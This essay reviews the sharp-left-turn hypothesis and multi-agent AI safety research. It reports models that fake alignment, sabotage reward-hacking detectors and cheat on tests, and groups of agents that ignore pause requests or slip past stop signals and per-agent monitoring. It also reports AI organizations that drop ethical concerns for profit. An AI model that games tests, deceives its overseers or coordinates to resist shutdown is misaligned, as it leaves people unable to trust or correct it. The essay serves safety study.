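Byrnes doubts that language models will ever make the sharp left turn. In Liron Shapira's *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he withdrew his earlier claim that they would "plateau", since even chess programs keep getting better at chess. But he still thought they had permanent shortcomings and struggled more the further a task was from their training data. He expected a different kind of AI to make the turn.

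Byrnes explained one reason in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post he published in March 2026. He described a language model that is trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given textbooks on the subject and asked to go beyond them. He predicted that it would fail. A student can build new concepts on top of one another because her brain changes as she studies, but the model's weights stay fixed while it reads. It has only a limited number of layers to process the text before it produces each word, and Byrnes thought these were too few to build up so many new concepts. To understand eigenvectors, for example, the model must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication.

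One commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself and read them back, so a long series of notes might substitute for new weights. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook, which the model still has to understand from scratch each time it produces a word. The commenter also thought that AI might be able to automate AI research without learning a new field, because it already knows the necessary statistics and engineering. Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment, so their disagreement about what a model would do remained untested.

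The Riemann proof is some evidence against Byrnes's view. In the same discussion, he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models weren't inventing useful new concepts. Also in March, according to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Tao was right, Claude and Alpöge found at least one of these. But it is hard to tell how new the concepts are while nobody understands the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

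### A threshold without a turn

Soares could not specify a capability threshold that would make him reconsider, but Yudkowsky had named the Riemann hypothesis as a dangerous threshold. Snider argues that AI has now crossed it and that the sharp left turn "didn't happen". Claude went from a friendly but limited chatbot to a superhuman mathematician that people can leave running unsupervised for weeks. It could have told Alpöge that the problem was too hard, or broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution, but Snider knew of no such incident.

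Yudkowsky was alarmed by the proof. He compared it to a company announcing that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which isn't weapons grade but comes from a process that may be able to enrich it further. He expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can test, including making better AI.

Snider has some evidence that alignment survived a large gain in ability, and by Carlsmith's standard we should give it some weight. But Soares expected alignment to fail when an AI mastered fields that would let it reshape the world, and proving theorems gives a model few new ways to resist its operators. A lack of news reports is also weak evidence about how a model behaved over months of work. One of Snider's commenters thought current alignment methods would fail the first time a superintelligence had a strong reason to defeat them. That could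 be true even if models behave well when doing mathematics.

The proof does show how easily people can miss an approaching threshold. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters expected the proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before it was announced. Claim 3 includes the possibility that people won't notice a transition in time, and forecasts this poor make that more plausible.

### The argument that alignment generalizes further

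In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge argued the reverse of Soares's central claim, and Pope has argued much the same. In Byrnes's summary of their position, people can usually judge an outcome long before they can produce it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. If training can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will already cover many things that nobody yet knows how to do. When the AI is unsure, it can ask or act cautiously.

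This is a good reason to expect an advanced AI to know what people want, but it doesn't show that the AI will want the same things. Yudkowsky's argument about goals concerned the AI's own motives. People must also be able to see what they are judging. Mathematicians can accept a proof that nobody has read because Lean can check it, but no program can check a 17-million-line plan for reorganizing an economy in the same way.

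Byrnes agreed that it would help if people supervised an AI closely and clarified their preferences after each discovery. But he expected developers to stop doing so once AI no longer needed them to select and build on its ideas. An autonomous learner might then also apply its inventiveness to its own drives. If it had been helpful because helpfulness satisfied some drive, it might find another way to satisfy that drive, as Ev's humans did with video games. Byrnes thought an AI's good motives could survive this stage but would not be safe by default.

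He also thought that obedience might not be enough to protect people. Some governments fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk that one will escape from a laboratory. An AI that tried to talk officials out of this research would need better judgement than the people who approved it, and it couldn't get that judgement simply by copying their preferences.

A commenter replied that developers give AI models a far more detailed account of human values than Ev gave her humans. The models learn from court judgments, philosophy and millions of personal stories, while Ev supplied only crude desires for things like food and comfort. Byrnes answered that nobody can settle the dispute by observing models that have not yet made the turn. This makes his claim about alignment almost as hard to refute as Soares's, though his version has a clearer test of capability.

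Carlsmith requires less of an AI than Millidge does. He thinks an AI with very strange motives could still be safe if it reliably rejected what he calls rogue options, such as resisting shutdown. An image classifier recognizes cats differently from a person and gets some doctored pictures wrong that no person would, but it can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI doesn't have to behave well in every imaginable situation, only in the dangerous ones it actually meets.

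Carlsmith wants the AI to judge the action itself rather than add up its consequences. A person who refuses to lie on principle won't tell one lie today to avoid telling five next week. An AI with the same attitude to instructions would accept shutdown, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. The 2015 shutdown model doesn't cover this kind of AI, because its agent chooses between honesty and deception by comparing expected scores. Carlsmith suspects that research on corrigibility has been held back by the habit of assuming that agents choose by comparing scores.

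Carlsmith mainly worries that an AI with a long-term goal will look for a harmful plan that its principles don't forbid. Suppose its principles have a 99% chance of ruling out any given route to taking control. The AI is probably safe if only one route exists, but if there are 100 and the chances are independent, its principles rule out all of them only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). His argument therefore works best for AIs with moderate abilities and few such routes. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than humans and have strange motives for rejecting power.

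### Experiments in which alignment failed

No case so far shows a model gaining broad new abilities and losing its alignment in the same transition, though researchers have produced the loss of alignment experimentally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

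Betley and colleagues also trained one version of the model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The misaligned model therefore seems to have learned the character of an assistant that secretly harms its users, not just a habit of writing insecure code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in smaller models by fine-tuning them on data such as bad medical advice. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Partway through training, the direction in which fine-tuning was changing the model's internal activity rotated sharply within a few steps, and the team found a matching transition in behaviour. This shows that small, regular updates can produce an abrupt failure of alignment. But the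 data taught the models no powerful new skills, so nothing resembling Claim 1 happened.

The damage was also easy to repair. In another 2025 study, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. Claim 3, by contrast, requires a failure that people can't correct in time.

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) describes something closer to a sharp left turn, because the model became misaligned at the same time as it learned a skill. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues first gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early with a signal that every test had passed. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning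 on real coding tasks where these tricks worked.

When the model learned to cheat, its misalignment rose sharply on all of the team's measures, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. It reasoned deceptively about appearing aligned in 50% of its responses to simple questions, such as what its goals were. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. A few successful tests could have falsely reassured OpenMind's developers in the same way.

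However, the skill was narrow, and the researchers had described it to the model beforehand. The fix also suggests a different mechanism from the one Soares proposed. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but its wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The model had apparently associated forbidden cheating with being a bad actor. If it had become misaligned because greater ability gave it new reasons to resist control, changing the instructions should have helped much less.

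Outside the laboratory, the first sign of a sharp left turn might be a new model that does worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. But a badly designed training run could have the same result, so researchers would have to compare the abilities and alignment of both models at each stage of training to determine whether a leap in ability caused the decline. The test results alone would show only that alignment can get worse in a newer model.

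A developer that noticed the problem and withheld the model would also have done what people will be unable to do, according to Claim 3. However, alignment tests catch only models that fail them, and a model that understood the tests and wanted to be released would have a reason to pass.

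## Can the hypothesis be restated for many systems?

Alignment tests usually examine one model at a time, so they could miss a sharp left turn that happened across a group of models. Krakovna's three claims don't require a single winner, which leaves room for many-system versions of the hypothesis. There are at least three:

- **Parallel version:** several developers' systems each make the transition separately.
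- **Copies version:** many copies of one model make the transition together.
- **Collective version:** no individual system changes much, but a group becomes far more capable through exchange, shared memory and division of labour, and its alignment fails.

In the parallel version, five companies each train a model that masters biology and stops accepting shutdown. In the copies version, one company trains such a model and starts a million copies of it. In the collective version, a company connects a million agents that are no more capable than last year's agents, but the network does biology that no agent could do alone, and nobody can stop it.

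The parallel and copies versions are both reconstructions. The parallel version applies Soares's argument about one system to each of several systems. The copies version has a close precedent in Agent-3 from *AI 2027*. Researchers have directly proposed the part of the collective version about capabilities, and some of them warn that such a group could resist control. They did not present it as a sharp left turn, so testing it against all three claims is also a reconstruction.

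### What counts as one AI?

Telling these versions apart requires a way of counting AI systems. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with Pando, an aspen grove in Utah that has about 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. If someone cuts down one tree, the others stay standing, yet by some estimates the whole grove is the largest single organism on Earth.

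"One AI" could mean a single conversation, all the conversations that run on one set of weights, a family of models that keeps its name and personality through several updates, or a character. Kulveit thought that the model behind the helpful assistant Claude could equally support a sneaky character called Fraud, and that developers could probably recreate Claude's character in a different model by fine-tuning it on enough data. He also thought it could be useful to treat all the leading models as one loosely coordinated group, since they learn from similar data in similar ways. He gave the example of European colonizers, who reshaped whole continents without a single shared plan.

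Yet another answer depends on how developers assign rewards in training. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes a hypothetical case in which Claude and GPT take turns responding and are rewarded as a single player. Training would then push them to help each other, though they share no weights. Two copies of one model would have opposed aims if each were rewarded for beating the other, even though their weights were identical.

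Each part of the hypothesis therefore needs its own unit of analysis. An ability belongs to whatever can use it, which may be a whole network of systems, while a goal belongs to whatever acts on it, which may be one conversation. Kulveit advised researchers to check whether their conclusions about alignment still hold if they count AI systems differently.

### Several separate turns

Soares's capability attractor supports the parallel version of the hypothesis at least as well as the single-system version. If systems reach the same attractor from many starting points, several teams' systems should reach it, though the argument doesn't establish how far apart in time they will arrive. The rest of his reasoning applies to each system separately.

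How many of the systems fail depends on how similar their developers' methods are. In the earlier example of five developers, each with an independent 10% chance of producing a dangerous AI, the chance that all five produce one is only 1 in 100,000. If the developers share one method that works for everyone or for no one, the chance of any failure drops from 41% to 10%, but a failure then leaves no aligned system.

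Similar training may also make the systems poor rivals. Many safety proposals set AIs against one another, and Kulveit pointed out that game theory's predictions depend on who the players are. He suggested holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands sword-fight for points. A real fight is hard because the same brain controls both hands and each side knows too much about the other.

If there is one dominant AI, people at least know that their task is to align it. But Millidge said in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that with many AIs, "we kind of have no real clue what's going on". The parallel version has the same problem because it explains how several misaligned systems could arise, but not what they would do to one another or to people, which depends on more than their goals.

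### One turn in many copies

In the copies version, the change happens in something all the copies share. The simplest case is a change in the weights. A training run ends, the company starts a million copies, and every one has the new abilities. The change could also happen in a memory that all the copies consult, so that a discovery by one improves the rest.

The capability attractor needs no adjustment here, since one model enters the basin and the company then copies it. The goal is harder to restate, since copies with identical weights can still have conflicting aims. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists a common base model as an advantage for a group of agents because it reduces misalignment within the group. Agreement among the copies helps people only if their shared aims are good.

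Copies might also act together without communicating. Suppose two copies can avoid shutdown only if both resist. Each gains 10 if both resist, loses 5 if it resists alone, and gets 0 if it complies. A copy that thinks the other is 95% likely to make the same choice expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25 from resisting. If the other system were instead an unrelated AI with only a 10% chance of resisting, the copy would expect 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 from resisting, so it would comply.

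This calculation uses evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Kulveit gave this as one way agents could coordinate without communicating. An agent that considers only the effects of its choice would reason differently, because its choice doesn't change what the other copy does. How far the copies act together therefore depends on their decision theory as well as their goals.

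Developers also benefit when the systems are copies of one model. A failure they find in one copy is evidence about the others, and they can correct the weights once for all of them. They must still stop every copy already running, including any that somebody has moved to another computer.

### A group more capable than its members

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that safety research has focused too much on a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. They propose that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends. It then combines the results into a report that none of the four could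 have produced alone.

They expect economic pressure to favour such arrangements, because a cheap specialist is often good enough and the most powerful model costs too much for most tasks. Communication standards such as the Model Context Protocol make it easier for agents to find and use one another's skills. The group doesn't need a manager, because agents could also buy skills from one another in a market.

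The change could be gradual or sudden. A sudden change might come from a better orchestrator, the program that divides up the work and assigns it. Suppose a project has ten tasks and, like the earlier sum with its ten digits, fails if any one of them goes wrong, here by going to an unsuitable agent. If errors are independent, an orchestrator that improves from 70% to 99% accuracy on each task raises the chance of assigning all ten correctly from about 3% to about 90%, even though none of the specialists has improved. This is the capability overhang behind Claim 1b, with coordination as the missing skill.

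Part of the case for a patchwork has weakened since Tomašev and colleagues made it. They cited the uneven abilities of individual agents and time horizons below three hours for most models, but METR now measures horizons of up to 27 hours. Stronger individual agents need less help from specialists. They also make the collective version of the hypothesis harder to observe in isolation, because a network's members and its organization are improving at the same time.

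In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further and call the idea of one self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't need to understand the economy those accounts helped to run. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, with the agents copying themselves, dividing up problems and combining the results.

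Their evidence from AI supports this conclusion less than they suggest. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce debates between points of view in their written reasoning, and that encouraging such debate makes the models more accurate. If one model can supply all sides of a useful debate, a single system may get some of the benefits of a society. The historical cases show that groups can make great leaps, but they don't rule out an AI doing so alone.

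### Henrich's threshold

The collective version works only if a group can cross an important threshold while its members stay the same. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich described such a threshold in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), which uses a model of human culture to explain why the people of Tasmania had such simple technology. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had also stopped making the bone tools their ancestors had used.

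In the model, N people learn a skill, and each tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is imperfect, so the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill by α. But results vary, with a spread of β, and a few learners surpass the teacher through luck or experiment. Henrich assumed that the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side.

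In this distribution, the average result is εβ above the most common one, where ε is a constant of about 0.577. The best of N people is, on average, about β ln N above the group's average. Copying the best person therefore gains β ln N, and the imperfections of copying change the result by −α + εβ. Together these give the change in average skill per generation:

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Skill grows only if N is above N* = exp(α/β − ε). If α/β is 5, the threshold is e^4.423, or about 83 people. A group of 50 loses about 0.5β of skill per generation, while a group of 100 gains about 0.2β. Harder skills have a higher α/β, so they need more people. At a ratio of 8, the threshold is about 1,670.

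Now suppose two groups of 50, each losing skill on its own, begin to learn from each other. They become one group of 100 and start to improve, although α and β are unchanged and nobody new has arrived. N counts the people who can learn from one another, so connecting the groups raises it from 50 to 100, which is past the threshold. For AI agents, a new communication channel could have the same effect as building many more agents. Import AI (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used a German website to draw on one another's work and cheat on a task, so someone other than the developer can open such a channel.

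A group slightly above the threshold improves very slowly, and making it ten times larger adds only 2.3β to its improvement per generation, so crossing the threshold does not itself cause a jump in ability. The change could still look abrupt in calendar time, because agents might copy one another every hour, while a generation of human learners takes decades. The model therefore supports a change from decline to growth in the collective version, but the suddenness in Claim 1b would have to come from something else.

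The figure of 83 is also not an estimate for AI, because nobody has measured α and β for groups of agents. Agents can copy files exactly, so if a skill fits completely in a file, there may be no loss for a larger group to overcome, in which case the threshold disappears. But exact copying alone doesn't improve the skill, since α and β are then both zero. The model applies best to skills that written notes convey badly, or to groups in which agents must reconstruct a method from someone else's results.

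### How well the model holds up

Henrich's most important assumption is that everyone can identify and copy the best performer. If people chose their teachers at random, the gain of β ln N would vanish and group size would make no difference. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, found that Henrich's main result survives if skills follow a bell curve, but warned against using the model to predict gains. Assuming perfect selection is cautious when explaining a loss, because worse selection would make the loss more likely. But the collective version of the hypothesis is about gains, and the same assumption makes those look too easy.

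AI agents may also have trouble with this step. In the research tests by Epoch AI, models overstated their own results, and a group that trusted such reports would copy the wrong member. Groups should therefore accumulate knowledge most easily in fields where results can be checked automatically, such as formal mathematics.

The evidence from people is mixed. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. But *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the model linking population size to complexity conflicts with the wider archaeological record. It also found that people in small societies often learn mainly from their parents rather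 than from the best expert. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less when complexity is defined by how much the parts of a tool depend on one another.

*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine et al., 2019) tested the idea with 543 students who made paper planes. Each student saw the planes made by one, two or four people in the previous generation. Over eight generations, flight distance increased by 1.21 metres when students saw one person's planes, hardly changed with two people's and fell slightly with four. The larger groups had better planes to copy at the start, but the students copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. An AI agent can process far more text at once than a person can remember, but it can still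 receive more reports than it can use well.

In Henrich's model, a group can cross a threshold without any change in its members. This shows that the collective version of the hypothesis is possible, but not that AI groups will cross such a threshold.

### Where is the goal in a group?

Besides capability, Soares's hypothesis requires something that pursues a goal, and this part is harder to apply to a group. A group could have a goal in at least two ways, or have none.

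If an orchestrator holds the goal and assigns all the work, Soares's argument applies to it, with the other agents as its tools. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that groups of deliberately limited agents would be safer than one general system. But they warn that an orchestrator with broad abilities and unrestricted access would bring back the single system at a higher level. They would limit orchestrators too, for example by giving each a narrow job and having several check one another.

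The goal might instead belong to the group as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues compare such groups to corporations, which can have aims that differ from those of their employees. Even simple voting can lead a group to a decision that most of its members would not make alone. Suppose three agents will each ignore a request to pause only if they believe both that the request is fake and that pausing would cause harm. The first agent believes both, the second believes only that the request is fake, and the third believes only that pausing would cause harm. If each decided alone, two of the three would pause. If they vote on the two questions separately, both beliefs win two to one, and the group ignores the request.

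This is a small example of a problem that the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes, in which a group lacks the corrigibility that its members have. If developers had tested the three agents separately, they would have found that most of them respond correctly.

Agents that have no incentive to resist individually can also gain one as a group. In the earlier shutdown example, deception was worthwhile because it cut the chance of shutdown from 50% to 10%. Suppose one agent acting alone can cut the chance only to 45%. Deception is then worth 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.2, compared with 7.5 for honesty, so the agent stays honest. If the whole group can cut the chance to 10% by acting together, and its members share the benefit, deception becomes worthwhile for each of them, even though their goals and individual abilities haven't changed. This is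 Soares's mechanism with the group's power in place of one system's intelligence, but it works only if the agents can coordinate.

Market prices combine the decisions of many buyers and sellers, and the result may be one that nobody wanted. The market as a whole has no goal to set, so neither the free goal parameter nor the incentive to protect a goal applies to it. A market could still be hard to stop. Suppose an agent starts three helpers, and each new helper starts three more, for four rounds in total. There are then 121 agents. If a stop signal has a 99% chance of reaching each one independently, it reaches all of them only about 30% of the time. If the agents it misses automatically take over unfinished work, the activity continues even though no agent has the goal of avoiding shutdown.

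### Can people notice and intervene?

A patchwork AGI might arrive at no clear moment, since testing any one agent would show nothing unusual. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups can solve and looking for clusters of agents that have begun to work together closely and persistently. They warn that a group with enough computing power could outcompete others and resist correction.

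Methods that examine one agent at a time have already failed when harmful work was split among several agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites an incident known as GTG-1002, in which people deliberately divided harmful tasks this way and Anthropic's monitoring failed. The incident supports the part of Claim 2 about techniques failing, but it doesn't show a group of agents developing a bad goal, because the harmful purpose came from the people who divided the tasks.

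Groups may also be easier to control than a single system. Agents that work together have to exchange messages, which people can record, limit or slow more easily than they can read a model's internal activity. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic pauses when activity rises too fast, and barriers between groups with different kinds of access. These measures work only if the agents use channels that people control. In the German website case, Import AI reports that the agents' activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened. That counts against Claim 3 for that group, but a more capable group might hide its channel better.

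### Claim by claim

The three versions give different answers to the claims:

| Claim | Parallel | Copies | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: capabilities generalize far | As plausible as for one system | As plausible as for one system | Possible if the group can select and combine good work |
| 1a: abilities generalize together | Within each system | In every copy | Only in fields the group's members cover between them |
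| 1b: the change is a jump | Possible, at different times | Possible, in all copies at once | Possible with a new orchestrator; Henrich's model gives a gradual change |
| 2: alignment techniques fail | Separately, or together if methods are alike | Together, if the copies have the same aims | Tests of individuals may miss the failure |
| 3: humans cannot prevent or correct it | One uncorrected system is enough | People must stop every copy, but can retrain them all at once | Harder to notice, perhaps easier to slow down |
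| One AI "singlehandedly" threatens the world | No | Only if the copies act as one agent | Only if the group acts as one agent |

The parallel version is coherent and needs the fewest new assumptions. Anyone who accepts Soares's argument for one system has little reason to think a sharp left turn could happen only once, unless the first system stops all the others. But his forecast of the outcome no longer follows, because several systems with different goals might fight, bargain or obstruct one another.

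The version of the hypothesis with copies of one AI is also coherent, and it can even keep the claim that there is a single winner. But its defenders have to show that training gave the copies aims they can share and that the copies would coordinate to pursue those aims, so it needs more argument than the version with a single AI.

The hypothesis can be coherently restated for a group of systems as the claim that the group's capability can rise sharply and that people may lose control of it. This is a full sharp left turn only if the group also pursues a goal, and the more tightly an orchestrator or shared purpose binds the group, the more it resembles the single agent of the original story. Without such a goal, the collective version no longer includes the free goal parameter or the deliberate resistance to correction. The remaining danger is that many agents together produce a result nobody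 intended. Retraining them might not help, since each agent could already be doing exactly what its user asked.

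## What happens to alignment when AI agents work in groups?

In the collective version of the hypothesis, a group becomes far more capable than its members and stops doing what people want, although no individual agent changes much. Researchers can now test parts of this by giving the same work to one agent and to a group. Most of the experiments date from 2026. The main questions for each are whether the group gained ability, whether its alignment got worse, and whether either change was sudden.

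Whether a group of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the baseline. Ten agents use about ten times as much computing power as one agent working for the same time, so a fair test gives the single agent a similar total budget. A group can also beat its average member just by containing one very good member.

### Do groups gain ability?

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest gain from teamwork. The team consisted of the models o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. After reviewing the team's earlier discussions, o3-mini proposed better ways to organize them, such as who should speak when and who should check whose work. The team learned from only 15 mathematics problems and then kept its methods fixed. On five tests of mathematics and physics, it got 66.7% of the answers right, compared with 48.8%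 for its strongest member and 58.7% for that member with roughly the whole team's computing budget.

Pappu and colleagues also calculated that a perfect judge who picked the best of the members' separate answers to each question would score 59.0%. The team therefore seems to have found some answers that no member found alone. On one competition problem, for example, all three members were wrong at first. Then o3-mini supplied the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the corrected reasoning.

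The gains were largest where the team could tell good reasoning from bad. A second team produced at least one correct solution to 87.9% of its science and logic questions but chose a correct one for only 72.8%. Henrich's model of culture assumes that learners can identify the best performer, which these agents often failed to do.

Other teams have done worse than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The best teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where members can work on separate parts. In planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. When a single agent could already get more than about 45% of the tasks in a set right,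 adding agents tended to lower the score.

If that pattern holds, better individual models will gain less from working together on a given task, though people will also give them harder tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes the 45% figure as a practical rule for the tasks tested, not a universal law. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that adding agents improved accuracy on reasoning tasks only up to a certain team size, after which accuracy fell sharply.

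Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar problem in software. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Each agent proposed changes to a shared program, and larger groups merged a smaller fraction of them. The drop was steep for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, whose 80-agent groups opened 876 and 980 proposals but closed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but mainly by avoiding one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 shared a lot of code and still merged most of it. All the games were bad, but the experiment compared groups with other groups, so it shows that coordination got harder with size, not that one agent would have built a better game.

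45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and searched more of the code. In the areas that both searched, they found about the same number of flaws for a given amount of work.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave four agents different sets of facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, so that the facts known to all four pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

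Shared memory is necessary for cultural accumulation among agents, but it isn't sufficient. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, where 27 agents work together for eight hours a day. The agents wrote detailed records and guides for newcomers but rarely reread them, and later rediscovered the same lessons. This evidence comes from field observation, not a controlled experiment.

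None of these studies found a group size at which ability suddenly jumped.

### Teams that put profit before ethics

Some groups of AI agents have scored better on their assigned goals than a single agent while behaving less ethically. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with an "AI organization", whose members all ran Claude Opus 4.1, on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. In ten tasks the agents advised a business, in scenarios based on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two they wrote software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

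On average, the organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents did. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans. On a scale from 0 to 1, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, and the organization 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers on the grounds that this would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. The organization proposed to find customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing.

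Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the gap in ethics scores remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Because an AI grader scored the business proposals, they also asked people to rate 74 of them, without telling the raters which came from organizations. The human ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organizations.

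The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager divided the work, and an agent that only had to make financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was fair. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but their colleagues ignored the emails and then stopped including those agents. In the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation even though its own program was more balanced. Having a reviewer can make matters worse, because each agent may assume that another is responsible for ethics.

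The higher business scores are weaker evidence of greater ability than they appear. Every task set profit against ethics, so a group could raise its business score by acting less ethically. The single agent could presumably have written the predatory loan plan if it had been willing to. With a newer model, Opus 4.5, the organizations' ethical disadvantage in the business tasks shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 and their business advantage shrank with it, from 0.550 to 0.062, which fits this explanation. Some of the original gain may still have come from greater ability, because the organizations tried a wider range of methods in the sepsis task.

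With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap also nearly closed in the sepsis task but did not change in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap in the GPT models they tested. Better training of individual models can therefore carry over to a group, but not reliably. The study compared finished arrangements and did not follow a group as its behaviour changed, so its results don't show whether alignment fell suddenly.

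### How cheating spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) followed the change as it happened. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. He told the agents not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. He preregistered 17 experiments and ran them with 20,111 agents, about 80% of which used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

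Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted each submission. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat by a teammate, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Some other models also cheated much more often when they saw a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

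The team members' instructions also contributed to the cheating. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A hint that cheating is acceptable may be enough to make an agent cheat, and a group is one source of such hints.

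Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record went on to cheat. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the record showed whether the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 20% of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 82% when the record showed the cheat as accepted.

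To test how far cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the earlier work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 others were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. Part of that difference may come from the problems, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat will probably lead its neighbours to cheat too. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

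The cheating also faded quickly. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. The cheating looks more like a response to the immediate situation than a lasting change of goals.

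Vaid's results don't show a gain in ability, because cheating passes a test without solving the problem. But alignment got worse, abruptly in an agent that saw its first accepted cheat and more gradually across a network.

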